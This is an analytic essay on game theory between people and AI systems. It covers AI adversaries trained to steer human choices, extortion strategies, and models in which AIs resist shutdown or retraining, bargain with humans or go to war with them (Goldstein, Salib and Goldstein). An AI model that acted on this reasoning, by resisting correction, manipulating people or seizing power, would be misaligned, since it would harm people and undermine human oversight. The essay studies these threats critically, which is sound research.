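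Steering becomes possible again if the steerer can find out, in a small fraction of the game, roughly which action the learner prefers in response to each policy. The steerer then commits to a policy with a safety margin for errors in the estimate. Zhang and colleagues show how to do this when the learner has two actions and always adjusts in a direction that raises its payoff, and when the learner uses a known type of gradient method with known step sizes.

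People who aren't hiding anything may be easy to read. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people performed a tracking task with a machine that estimated how much they cared about staying on target. The estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds of active effort and dropped rapidly when people became passive. The machine was assisting people with a simple goal, so this is a best case for it.

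Even a steerer who knows everything about the learner may be unable to compute the best plan. Assos and colleagues consider a learner that always plays the action with the best record so far. They prove that no efficient method can get as close as desired to the best plan in every general-sum game, unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions. This result gives people little protection against being steered. The proof concerns short games in which the best plan earns only one more point than the alternatives, and a steerer may be content with a good plan. The learner in the proof also lacks the no-regret guarantee, and whether the result holds for learners that have it is an open question.

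### Who steers whom

Either player can be the steerer. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) makes the human the steerer, against one or more learning programs. The guarantee that Deng and colleagues proved for one program fails against two. In one example, the programs earn 1 each by coordinating on either of two outcomes. The human earns 1 in the first outcome and nothing in the second, and cannot influence which one the programs choose. If the programs start with the second, both can stay there with no regret. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for such games, based on the worst way the programs might coordinate, but it requires programs that meet a stricter standard than no regret.

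In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), people playing rock, paper, scissors learned to exploit predictable computer opponents, even when this meant dropping a choice that had just won or repeating one that had just lost. But *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites work by Brockbank and colleagues in which people typically gained no visible advantage over patterned opponents for tens of rounds, so an AI that changed its pattern every few rounds would probably avoid being exploited.

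In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an AI, the adversary, to steer people's choices. Because people respond slowly, the adversary practised on a neural network that had been trained to predict human choices from ordinary recordings of people doing a task. The researchers then tested the adversary on real people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, with the goal of getting people to prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just give the target more. After training on a model of 484 people, it got 157 new participants to choose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations,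 it first rewarded the target heavily, then, once the simulated person had settled on it, placed rewards on the other square, where they went unnoticed.

The adversary's success depended on having the right model of the learner. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and tried it on the simulated people, the target's share was only 58 percent. When they trained one against the simulated people and tried it on the algorithm, the share was 55 percent. This fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that steering a learner requires knowing more about it than the fact that it learns.

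In another task, people had to press a key for common symbols and not press it for rare ones. They made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order of the symbols, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary could change only the order and received no information about how each person was doing.

In the third task, which involved trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose how much to return. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than an opponent that behaved randomly did. Another, trained to equalise earnings, repaid generously at first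 to encourage investment and then shared the proceeds, which narrowed the gap between the players' earnings.

These experiments reverse the roles in Harris and Suo's simulations. The people were still learning, while the adversary had finished training and followed a fixed reaction rule. Its advantage in learning speed came entirely from this earlier training. Dezfouli and colleagues tried training runs of up to 900,000 steps for the two-square task, and the simulated games lasted 100 choices. An AI may therefore be able to steer people without learning anything during the encounter.

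*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper, proposes detecting such hidden reward schedules by fitting very small neural networks to people's choices. One version of the paper describes the manipulation as reshaping people's whole pattern of decisions, but another finds that, in the two-option task, only responses to unrewarded choices change significantly. If the narrower finding is right, an auditor should pay particular attention to what people do after an unrewarded choice.

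The same methods can be used against AI systems. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses a two-option reward task and a trust task of this kind to test whether language models resist manipulation.

### Extortion and refusal

People who recognise that a partner is exploiting them can refuse to go along, like the human who holds out in the quantity game. Researchers have tested this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains Press and Dyson's discovery that a rule based only on the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortionate rule of this type gives its user a fixed multiple of what the other player gains from cooperation.

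*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which people played against either extortionate or generous programs. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, describes the design. First-year biology students played 60 rounds. Each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 cents and the other earned nothing. The students knew they would face the same opponent for many rounds, but not that it was a program.

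The most extortionate program never cooperated in the round after the student defected. It cooperated 69 percent of the time after mutual cooperation and 54 percent of the time after it had defected against a student who cooperated. As a result, in the long run the program earns three times as much above 10 cents a round as the student does. A student who always cooperates earns about 19 cents a round, and the program earns about 37. Constant defection would bring the student only 10 cents, so a student who cares only about money does better to accept the unequal terms.

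Many people evidently cared about more than money. The extortionate programs outscored every student they played but earned less than the generous programs. Hilbe and colleagues found that students punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully. Under the threefold rule, each cent a student gave up this way cost the program three. But the refusal couldn't change the program's behaviour, because its rule was fixed. A machine like the one in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, which compares its own results under slightly different rules, might have learned from this resistance to demand less.

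Later work found conditions under which extortion pays. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with either program, and more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may see little point in punishing a machine, or they may give up once they realise that punishment doesn't work. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, a 2019 study, reports the effect stated in its title.

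D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people also tried to extort one another in repeated games, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to collapse.

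## Opponents of comparable strength and learning speed

A reader of Harris and Suo's second post asked how their measure would work in chess or Go. A chess player whose pieces control the centre seems to have a kind of power, closer to the ability to respond to whatever the opponent does. Both players only want to win, so it isn't the power to achieve many different goals. Harris agreed that this was a weakness of the definition. He and Suo had assumed a vast gap in learning speed to keep the problem tractable, so their model could only represent a chess match between a human and a superintelligent AI. He said such a match would be a very distorted version of a contest between rough equals.

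Part of the problem is specific to games like chess, where each player has only one goal, so averaging over goals achieves little. The rest arises in any game where both players keep learning.

### Several equilibria, several answers

Harris and Suo fixed the human's policy because a game between two players who both adapt can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs.

Suppose a human and an AI want to meet at a stadium with two gates. Each has its own reward for meeting at each gate, and both get nothing if they miss each other:

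| | AI goes north | AI goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Human goes north | human 0.9, AI 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Human goes south | 0, 0 | human 0.4, AI 0.8 |

Both players going north is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going south. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises at odds that leave the other indifferent between the gates. The AI then goes north 31 percent of the time, and the human's expected payoff is only 0.28 at either gate.

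To turn these payoffs into POWER, let all four rewards be random numbers between 0 and 1, known to both players, and average over many draws. The result depends on how the players settle the matter:

| Convention | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Meet at the human's favourite gate | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Meet at the AI's favourite gate | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Always meet at the north gate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
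| Randomise | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every convention in the table is a Nash equilibrium for every draw, so the human's POWER can be anything from 0.20 to 0.67 with the same gates, rules and range of goals.

Harris and Suo's procedure gives a single answer because the order of training selects an equilibrium. A human who trains with an AI that picks gates at random learns to go to their own favourite gate. The AI then has to go there too, which gives the human 0.67 and the AI 0.50. In this game the human gains from being unable to adapt, whereas in the three-room example the same inability accounted for most of the human's loss.

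Players who both adapt may also fail to agree on any equilibrium. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, studied a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* that partners can complete only together. Agents trained by standard methods kept switching between recipes when their partners were adapting too. Biswas and colleagues instead trained simulated humans against a set of fixed robots, then trained a new robot against those simulated humans. The simulated humans learned to wait until the robot revealed which recipe it was making, and the new robot learned to commit first. With eight adaptive partners it had not trained with, the new robot succeeded an average of 90 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for the next-best method. No real people took part, and the partners had no conflict of interest, whereas at the stadium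 both players would want to commit first.

### Learning that never settles

A game with only one equilibrium has a different problem, which is that the players may never reach it. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players who learn the game at the same rate by repeating whatever has worked. The share of the time that a player gives to a move changes at this rate:

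share × (the move's average payoff − the player's overall average payoff)

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The human starts by playing each move a third of the time, while the AI plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper earns the human an average of 0.25 a round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so the human shifts towards paper. That makes scissors the AI's best move, and as the AI shifts towards scissors, the human does better with rock. Both players keep adjusting to each other in this way.

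The players' shares never spiral in to the equilibrium, because the product of all six shares, three for each player, stays constant. The proportional growth rates of the human's shares add up to −3 times the human's average payoff, and those of the AI's shares add up to −3 times the AI's. One player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so the two sums cancel. The product would be (1/3)⁶, or 1/729, at the equilibrium, but in the example it starts at 1/864 and stays there.

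Giving the AI a higher learning rate wouldn't end the cycling, because a weighted version of the same product would stay constant instead. The convergence results for large speed gaps don't apply here, since the AI's best response jumps from one move to another as the human's odds of playing each move change. If the human stops learning, the cycling stops and the AI settles on whichever move does best against the human's fixed odds.

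Sato and colleagues next let ties favour one player. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. Audiences prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport, and one broadcaster has the better programmes in each category. When a tie gave one player 0.25 and took 0.25 from the other, learning was chaotic from three of the five starting points for which they report measurements, meaning that a tiny difference in where the players started grew until it changed the whole course of play. When the amount was 0.5, learning was chaotic from four of the five. Orderly and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance which a given start would produce.

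In the long run, every path earned the players the same on average as the equilibrium, although with larger swings. But when play follows an orderly cycle, a player who learns to extrapolate it will gain at the expense of one who can't. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, because in both cases there is nothing left to predict. Two players who learn equally fast are therefore evenly matched only if they are also about equally good at forecasting each other.

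Economists once thought that learning would naturally lead players to an equilibrium. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), Lloyd Shapley overturned that belief in 1964 with a three-by-three game in which players who respond to each other's past choices never reach the only equilibrium. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites cases of cycling or chaos in more practical settings, including auctions with automated bidders.

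A better learning rule would not necessarily prevent these failures. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth uncoupled rule that responds only to current play can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, even among games that have only one equilibrium. Learning is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. A human and an AI who don't know each other's goals have to learn this way.

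One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three players with two options each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who differs gets a payoff of 1, and in the only equilibrium all three choose each option half the time. If one of player 3's two payoffs for differing rises to 1.083, players 2 and 3 still choose evenly in the new equilibrium, but player 1 chooses its first option 52 percent of the time.

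Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must move player 1 in the same way in both whenever the players' odds are the same. In the new game it must leave player 1 at 52 percent, because that is the equilibrium. It must then do the same in the original game, so it doesn't move player 1 back to 50 percent there. The same is true of the other two players. Every diagonal entry in the stability test from the quantity game is therefore zero, but an equilibrium that attracts the players from all sides needs those entries to have a negative sum. Hart and Mas-Colell's other example has only two players, who each choose a point in a disc.

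Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games. In general, they can also reach correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell found in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment randomly and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes learners who anticipate where play is heading and can reach the equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample. But as *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes, researchers still know of no computationally manageable rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

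### What power means in chess

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same payoff, called the value of the game. With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, so a player's power could be defined as the value of the position. This measure is exact but is of little use for games between people, because it gives a beginner and a grandmaster the same power in the same position, even if the beginner has no hope of finding the winning moves.

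Mobility, the number of moves available, comes closer to what Harris's reader had in mind. A knight in the centre of an empty board can reach eight squares, while one in the corner can reach two. Suppose an opponent has four possible plans of attack. A player in an open position can answer three of them, and a player in a cramped position can answer only one. Both positions lose against perfect play, so they have the same value. Against an equal who might choose any of the four plans, the open position survives three times out of four and the cramped one only once. That advantage disappears against an AI that can predict exactly how a fixed human will reply, since it will choose a plan the human can't answer.

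Harris suspected that POWER and mobility would pick out much the same positions if one player moved at random and the other had a range of goals about which pieces to keep or capture. Even so, counting legal moves gives a useless move as much weight as a winning one. A player with thirty legal moves may be about to lose whichever one they choose.

A third definition takes the opponent's skill into account. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, starts with a policy for every player. A player's POWER is the most it could earn by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs, averaged over its possible goals. On a team project, for example, a member has the most POWER if everyone else does exactly what that member wants, and the least if everyone else sabotages the work.

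In a chess game between two beginners, both have the power to win, because perfect play by either would easily beat the other. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each beginner's POWER is close to 1 and the total is close to 2, although the actual results always add up to zero. Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game, the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant, and equals it only when their policies form a Nash equilibrium. The surplus comes from mistakes, which the player could correct and the opponent could exploit. As both players improve, the surplus shrinks and POWER becomes scarcer.

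Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, the human always plays rock and the AI always plays paper. The AI's POWER is 1 under both Harris and Suo's definition and Stavrianos's. Harris and Suo would give the human −1, because they count what the fixed policy earns. Stavrianos would give the human 1, because switching to scissors would win every round until the AI responded. The difference is what the human loses by being unable to change policy.

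A reader objected that the theorem was obvious, since in a constant-sum game better play by one side leaves less for the other. Turner replied that he hadn't believed it at first, because he expected total POWER to be constant however well or badly the players played. A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only directly opposed goals. At the other extreme, when the players share a single payoff, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a partial result that POWER is not scarce. Unrelated goals lie in between. Stavrianos hoped a more general theorem would show that an AI with unrelated goals has an incentive to compete with people for POWER, but the constant-sum result doesn't establish this.

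The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first, as Turner acknowledged. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver convincingly threatens to tear off their own steering wheel, the other will swerve. Stavrianos's measure takes the other driver's policy as given, so it doesn't count the power to change that policy.

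### Retaliation, reputation and cooperation

When equals meet repeatedly, each can make the other's future earnings depend on how the other behaves now. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, for example, each player earns 30 cents per round if both cooperate and 10 cents if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 cents and the other player earns nothing.

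Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Let *δ* be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the current one, which could also represent the chance that there is a next round. A player who always cooperates can expect:

30 + 30*δ* + 30*δ*² + … = 30/(1 − *δ*)

A player who defects earns 50 once and 10 in every later round:

50 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

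Cooperating pays at least as much as defecting when 30 ≥ 50(1 − *δ*) + 10*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. At a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 300 cents and defecting is worth 140. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 50 and defecting about 57, so the threat is too weak. The threat also fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect, and by the same reasoning they defect in every earlier round.

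Cooperation depends on how quickly players retaliate as well as how patient they are. If a player needs *n* rounds to notice a defection and respond, the defector earns 50 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes *δⁿ* ≥ 1/2. If a human takes five rounds to respond and an AI takes one, the AI's threat deters the human when the human's *δ* is at least 0.5, but the human's threat deters the AI only when the AI's *δ* is at least 0.87. A gap in speed can therefore undermine cooperation by weakening the slower player's threat, even if both players would prefer to cooperate.

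A human with a fixed policy could retaliate if that policy included retaliation, but Harris and Suo's training wouldn't produce such a policy. Against an AI that cooperates at random half the time, the human earns an average of 15 cents a round by cooperating and 30 by defecting, so the human learns to always defect. The trained AI's best response is to defect as well, and each earns 10 cents a round instead of the 30 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

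Reputation requires the other player to be uncertain. Suppose an AI with a weight of 0.9 doesn't know whether the human will retaliate forever or tolerate anything. Exploiting a tolerant human is worth 500 cents to the AI, exploiting a retaliator is worth 140, and cooperating is worth 300 either way. The AI does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance of facing a retaliator is above 56 percent. A human who has retaliated in earlier dealings might raise the AI's estimate above that level. A tolerant human might do the same by bluffing, but not if their policy is fixed and the AI already knows it.

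Equally matched players may still fail to cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that most reasonably complex games have infinitely many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. If both players in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. Both would do better if each began by cooperating and then copied the other's last move, which is also an equilibrium. Learners that ignore each other's learning often end up defecting.

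Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way for equally matched AIs to avoid this. Their agents played half of their 100-round training games against another learner and half against a simple fixed policy chosen at random. They had to work out during each game which kind of opponent they faced. The agents learned to cooperate, but they defected if the researchers identified each opponent in advance or trained them only against other learners.

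Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to mutual extortion. An agent that had learned to adapt to its opponent within a game could be exploited, and a new agent that trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort unfair terms. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. The two agents learned equally fast, though each adapted quickly within a game and changed its underlying policy slowly between games. Both were small networks playing one simple game, and people may respond to extortion differently, as Hilbe and colleagues' students did.

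Equals can benefit from each other more directly when their interests don't conflict. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) describes simulations in which two agents had to identify the same hidden state from noisy signals, and one could see the other's choice before making its own. Agents with a reliable internal model of their environment typically learned about twice as fast together as alone. Without such a model, the speed advantage disappeared.

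### Fixed humans, leaders, rule-makers and equals

In the quantity game, the player who shapes the outcome changes with the assumptions about who adapts:

| Case | What shapes the outcome | Human's and AI's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human | What the human learned before the AI arrived | 18 and 9 after learning alone; 13.5 and 20.25 after learning beside an AI that sells about 6 units at random |
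| Anticipating human | The human's choice, made with the AI's response in mind | 18 and 9 |
| AI with a reaction rule | The AI's rule, if the human adapts to it | 3 and 33 under the harshest rule |
| Equals | Both players' commitments, patience and past behaviour | 16 each in the Nash equilibrium; 18 each if they cooperate |

Two equal players can each keep earning 18 a round only if they are patient enough. A player who sells 4.5 units instead of 3 earns 20.25 once, then 16 a round if the other player returns to the Nash quantity permanently. Each player must therefore value next round's profit at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53, as much as this round's. The calculation assumes that the players will stay equal, and a player who expects to be weaker later has a separate reason to fight now.

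Some of Harris and Suo's findings probably apply to evenly matched opponents too. In their model, the human loses POWER partly because the AI's freedom makes the human's own rewards harder to predict. Equals whose rewards depend on each other's actions would both have this problem, so each could still prefer that the other had fewer options, even if their goals were unrelated. The imbalance between the two sides should not carry over, because it comes from the AI knowing exactly what the human will do. The trap in the corridor is also less likely to work, because an equal could foresee it and stay out, or threaten to retaliate.

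A player facing an equal isn't guaranteed the leader's advantage either, because the opponent might also try to lead. If both players commit to the leader's 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

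## Bargaining while the AI's advantage is still growing

Harris and Suo's model doesn't suit the period before AIs learn vastly faster than people. In that period, people could still win a fight but can see their chances getting worse, which gives them a reason to fight that doesn't depend on how much the two sides' goals differ.

Fast learning doesn't always make a player stronger. In the quantity game, it gave the AI no lasting advantage over a myopic human. An AI's strength grows only if what it learns accumulates, for example as better software, more money or better weapons. The rest of the argument assumes that the AI's learning does accumulate.

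### Why most conflicts end in a deal

The relevant theory comes from the study of war, chiefly from papers by the political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006). In this theory, two sides want the same resource. Fighting gives each a chance of taking all of it but destroys something of value, so both could do better by dividing the resource peacefully.

The following numbers are an illustration. A resource yields 1 unit per period for ever, and a human and an AI each value the next period's yield 0.9 times as much as the current one's. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Fighting costs each side 1, and the winner keeps everything. If each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth this much to each:

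0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

The fight destroys 2 of the 10 units. If the two sides divide every period's yield instead, and each gets at least 0.4, neither does worse than by fighting. Such a division exists whenever fighting destroys value and the two sides agree on the odds of winning.

The human and the AI may fight because they disagree about the odds. Suppose they are dividing something worth 10, and each would lose 1 by fighting. If both believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning it all, each expects to gain 6 by fighting, and no division of 10 can give 6 to both. War can also break out between sides that agree about everything, if one can't trust the other to keep the deal.

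### A promise that the AI would break

Suppose now that the human's chance of winning is 0.5 in this period and 0.1 from the next period on, because the AI is learning quickly.

| | Human's value of fighting | AI's value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| This period | 4 | 4 |
| Any later period | 0 | 8 |

Once the AI is stronger, the human would get nothing by fighting, so the AI has no reason to concede anything. The most it can offer today is the whole current yield, so peace is worth at most 1 to the human. The human therefore does better to fight now, which is worth 4.

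The AI gets 4 as well, although a permanent equal split would have given each side 5. The AI would gladly promise such a split today, but next period keeping the promise would be worth 5 to it, while fighting would be worth 8. It could even keep the whole 10 without a fight, since the human would gain nothing by resisting. A human who foresees this won't accept the promise.

This result doesn't depend on the AI being a hard bargainer. Even if the human could later claim all 2 units that the two sides saved by not fighting, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, still less than 4. An AI with savings could solve the problem by paying in advance. If it handed over 3.5 units today along with the current yield, the human would get 4.5 and the AI would keep 5.5.

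Slower growth also prevents the fight. Suppose the human's chance of winning falls by 0.05 each period until it reaches 0.1. Fighting next period will still be worth 3.5 to the human, so the AI will have to concede that much then. Today it needs to offer only 0.85 of the current yield, because 0.85 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4, which is what the human would get by fighting now. The AI's offer then falls by 0.05 each period, to 0.5 in the eighth, and after that it offers nothing. The human never does better by fighting, and the AI gets 6 instead of the 4 it would get from a fight today. If the first drop were more than about 0.067, the fight would still happen.

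Slower growth keeps the peace in this example, but the human still ends up just as weak and eventually receives nothing.

A binding agreement can do both. If a court could guarantee the human the whole first yield and a third of each later one, peace would be worth 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4 to the human and 6 to the AI. If the human's later share were slightly more than a third, both sides would strictly prefer peace to fighting. The AI gains by being unable to break its word, just as the car buyer in Harris's comments gained by being unable to pay more than $5,000.

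### Goldstein's forecast of conflict

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He assumes that much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and that vastly stronger ones would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants.

Goldstein expects AIs to keep getting stronger as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps as AIs begin to improve themselves. He worries most about sudden jumps, citing later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can bargain through a gradual shift, as in the example where the human's chances fall by 0.05 at a time. The declining side may start a war while it still can, and the rising side may anticipate this and attack first. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial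 Intelligence*, had already complained that writers on AI risk neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat.

Some agreements would change the balance of strength. If people let an AI improve itself, they will face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation, while an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even limited improvement shifts power. This seems too pessimistic, since a limit on the rate of improvement is a compromise, and the gradual example shows that such a limit could be enough to prevent a fight. Checking that the AI respects the limit is the harder problem.

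Poor measurement also makes the two sides more likely to disagree about the odds. Nobody has ever fought such a war, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win one. Both sides may bluff, and Goldstein adds that people may refuse to bargain at all if they assume that an AI will always be docile.

He also fears that a war would be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare cities because they want the enemy to spare theirs, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that holds back while the other doesn't gets nothing, so each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

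Goldstein proposes better tests of AI capabilities, caps on their growth, more trade with AIs and a role for them in democratic institutions. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. The caps directly address the shift in strength, but the territory might make it worse because, as he points out, control of valuable ground can give its owner a lasting advantage.

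### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop the proposal about trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). They recommend giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their recommendation concerns moderately powerful AIs, which might escape or defeat human control but would risk something by trying.

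Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer has a reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, so the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game between humans and AIs. If each side leaves the other alone, both get 3,000. If both attack, they get 1,000 each. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

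The payoffs are assumptions, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* acknowledges that other plausible payoffs would produce a different kind of game. The abstract of an earlier version said that humans and AIs "will be trapped" in a prisoner's dilemma by default, while the 2026 version says that they "will likely be".

Salib and Goldstein object to the seemingly simpler option of giving AIs a right not to be shut down. They argue that this right only transfers value from humans to AIs, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it later, especially if they expected to lose strength. The arrangement is also fragile because it depends on how much a lone attacker would gain. An AI will submit to human control only if the right is worth at least 1,000 to it, which is what it would get by rebelling. Humans will prefer control to leaving the AI alone only if they keep at least 3,000. A transfer of 1,500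 meets both conditions if a lone attacker gets 5,000, but no transfer can meet both if the attacker gets 3,999.

Trade, by contrast, creates value for both sides. In the model, each exchange earns each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 available from a surprise attack. An agreement not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war might leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract to supply a vaccine in return for computing time.

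The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but with enough discounting no number would suffice. With *δ* again as the weight on the next round, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). This is 30 when *δ* is 0.9, and it exceeds 5,000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. That much patience is implausible if the two sides trade once a year, but modest if they trade daily, because it then means valuing next year about 0.8 times as much as this one.

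The model's payoffs are also fixed, which is a problem because the danger comes from an AI that is growing stronger. Suppose that in the earlier illustration trade doubles the yield to 2 units per period, but only while peace lasts. If the AI can still take everything from the next period on, peace is worth at most 2 to the human, who still prefers fighting, which is worth 4. The extra wealth doesn't help unless the human can keep some of it.

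Trade can give the human a way to secure a share of what is produced in later periods. If the extra unit depends on human work, the human can threaten to stop working, even with little chance of winning a fight. The human needs only about 0.23 of the 2 units in each later period for peace to be worth more than 4. The AI would keep the other 1.77, well above the 1 unit it would have without human help. This is a stronger argument for trade than the number of exchanges, but it holds only while the AI still needs the work.

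Salib and Goldstein think an AI might still gain from trading with people, even if AIs become better than people at everything. They compare the AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines.

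If the AI were short of energy instead, people would be competing with it for the resource it most needed, and it would do better to let them starve. The outcome depends on both how capable the AI is and which resource is scarce.

Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded have less religious violence today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither finding concerns a partner whose abilities might soon far exceed everyone else's.

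Even profitable trade doesn't rule out war, because attacking remains the best response to an attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs are unchanged, a side does better by attacking first when it thinks its chance of being attacked is above 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, the chance has to exceed 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would also reassure AIs that people intend to cooperate.

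### Whether there are two sides at all

Both papers treat humanity as a single player, but the people who decide whether to start a conflict may not be the ones who suffer from it. Salib and Goldstein point out that a developer gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A developer might therefore provoke a conflict that humanity as a whole would rather avoid.

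AIs may not act as a single party either. Salib and Goldstein answer that millions of copies of one system with the same goal might act as one decision-maker. Goldstein describes how different AIs could learn to cooperate, first through strikes and pooled funds and later through their own police forces. He adds that a war wouldn't require an AI government, since most modern wars are civil wars. In a discussion of *the argument for near term human disempowerment through ai*, one participant thought that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for people would plausibly try to take control. The participant found the outcome hard to predict if the agent wasn't unified or had some concern for people.

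One of Goldstein's suggestions is to build AIs with very different designs so that they have difficulty coordinating. That would make a joint attack harder, but nobody could then make a promise on behalf of all AIs. Ordinary contracts don't need such a promise because each one binds only the parties that sign it, but for the same reason they can't stop an AI that hasn't signed one from attacking.

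### An AI that outgrows the bargain

Salib and Goldstein concede that their remedy is limited, because an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, and needed nothing from them, would have no reason to keep trading. The wealth it earned through its contracts might even help it reach that position.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would still reduce the risk overall. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack, so at worst the rights would postpone a war. But postponing a war can make it harder for people to win. In the illustration, waiting one period cuts the human's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1, and Salib and Goldstein accept that people would have no hope against an AI that had become dominant. The case for rights is therefore weaker if an AI without them is less likely to attack than in their model.

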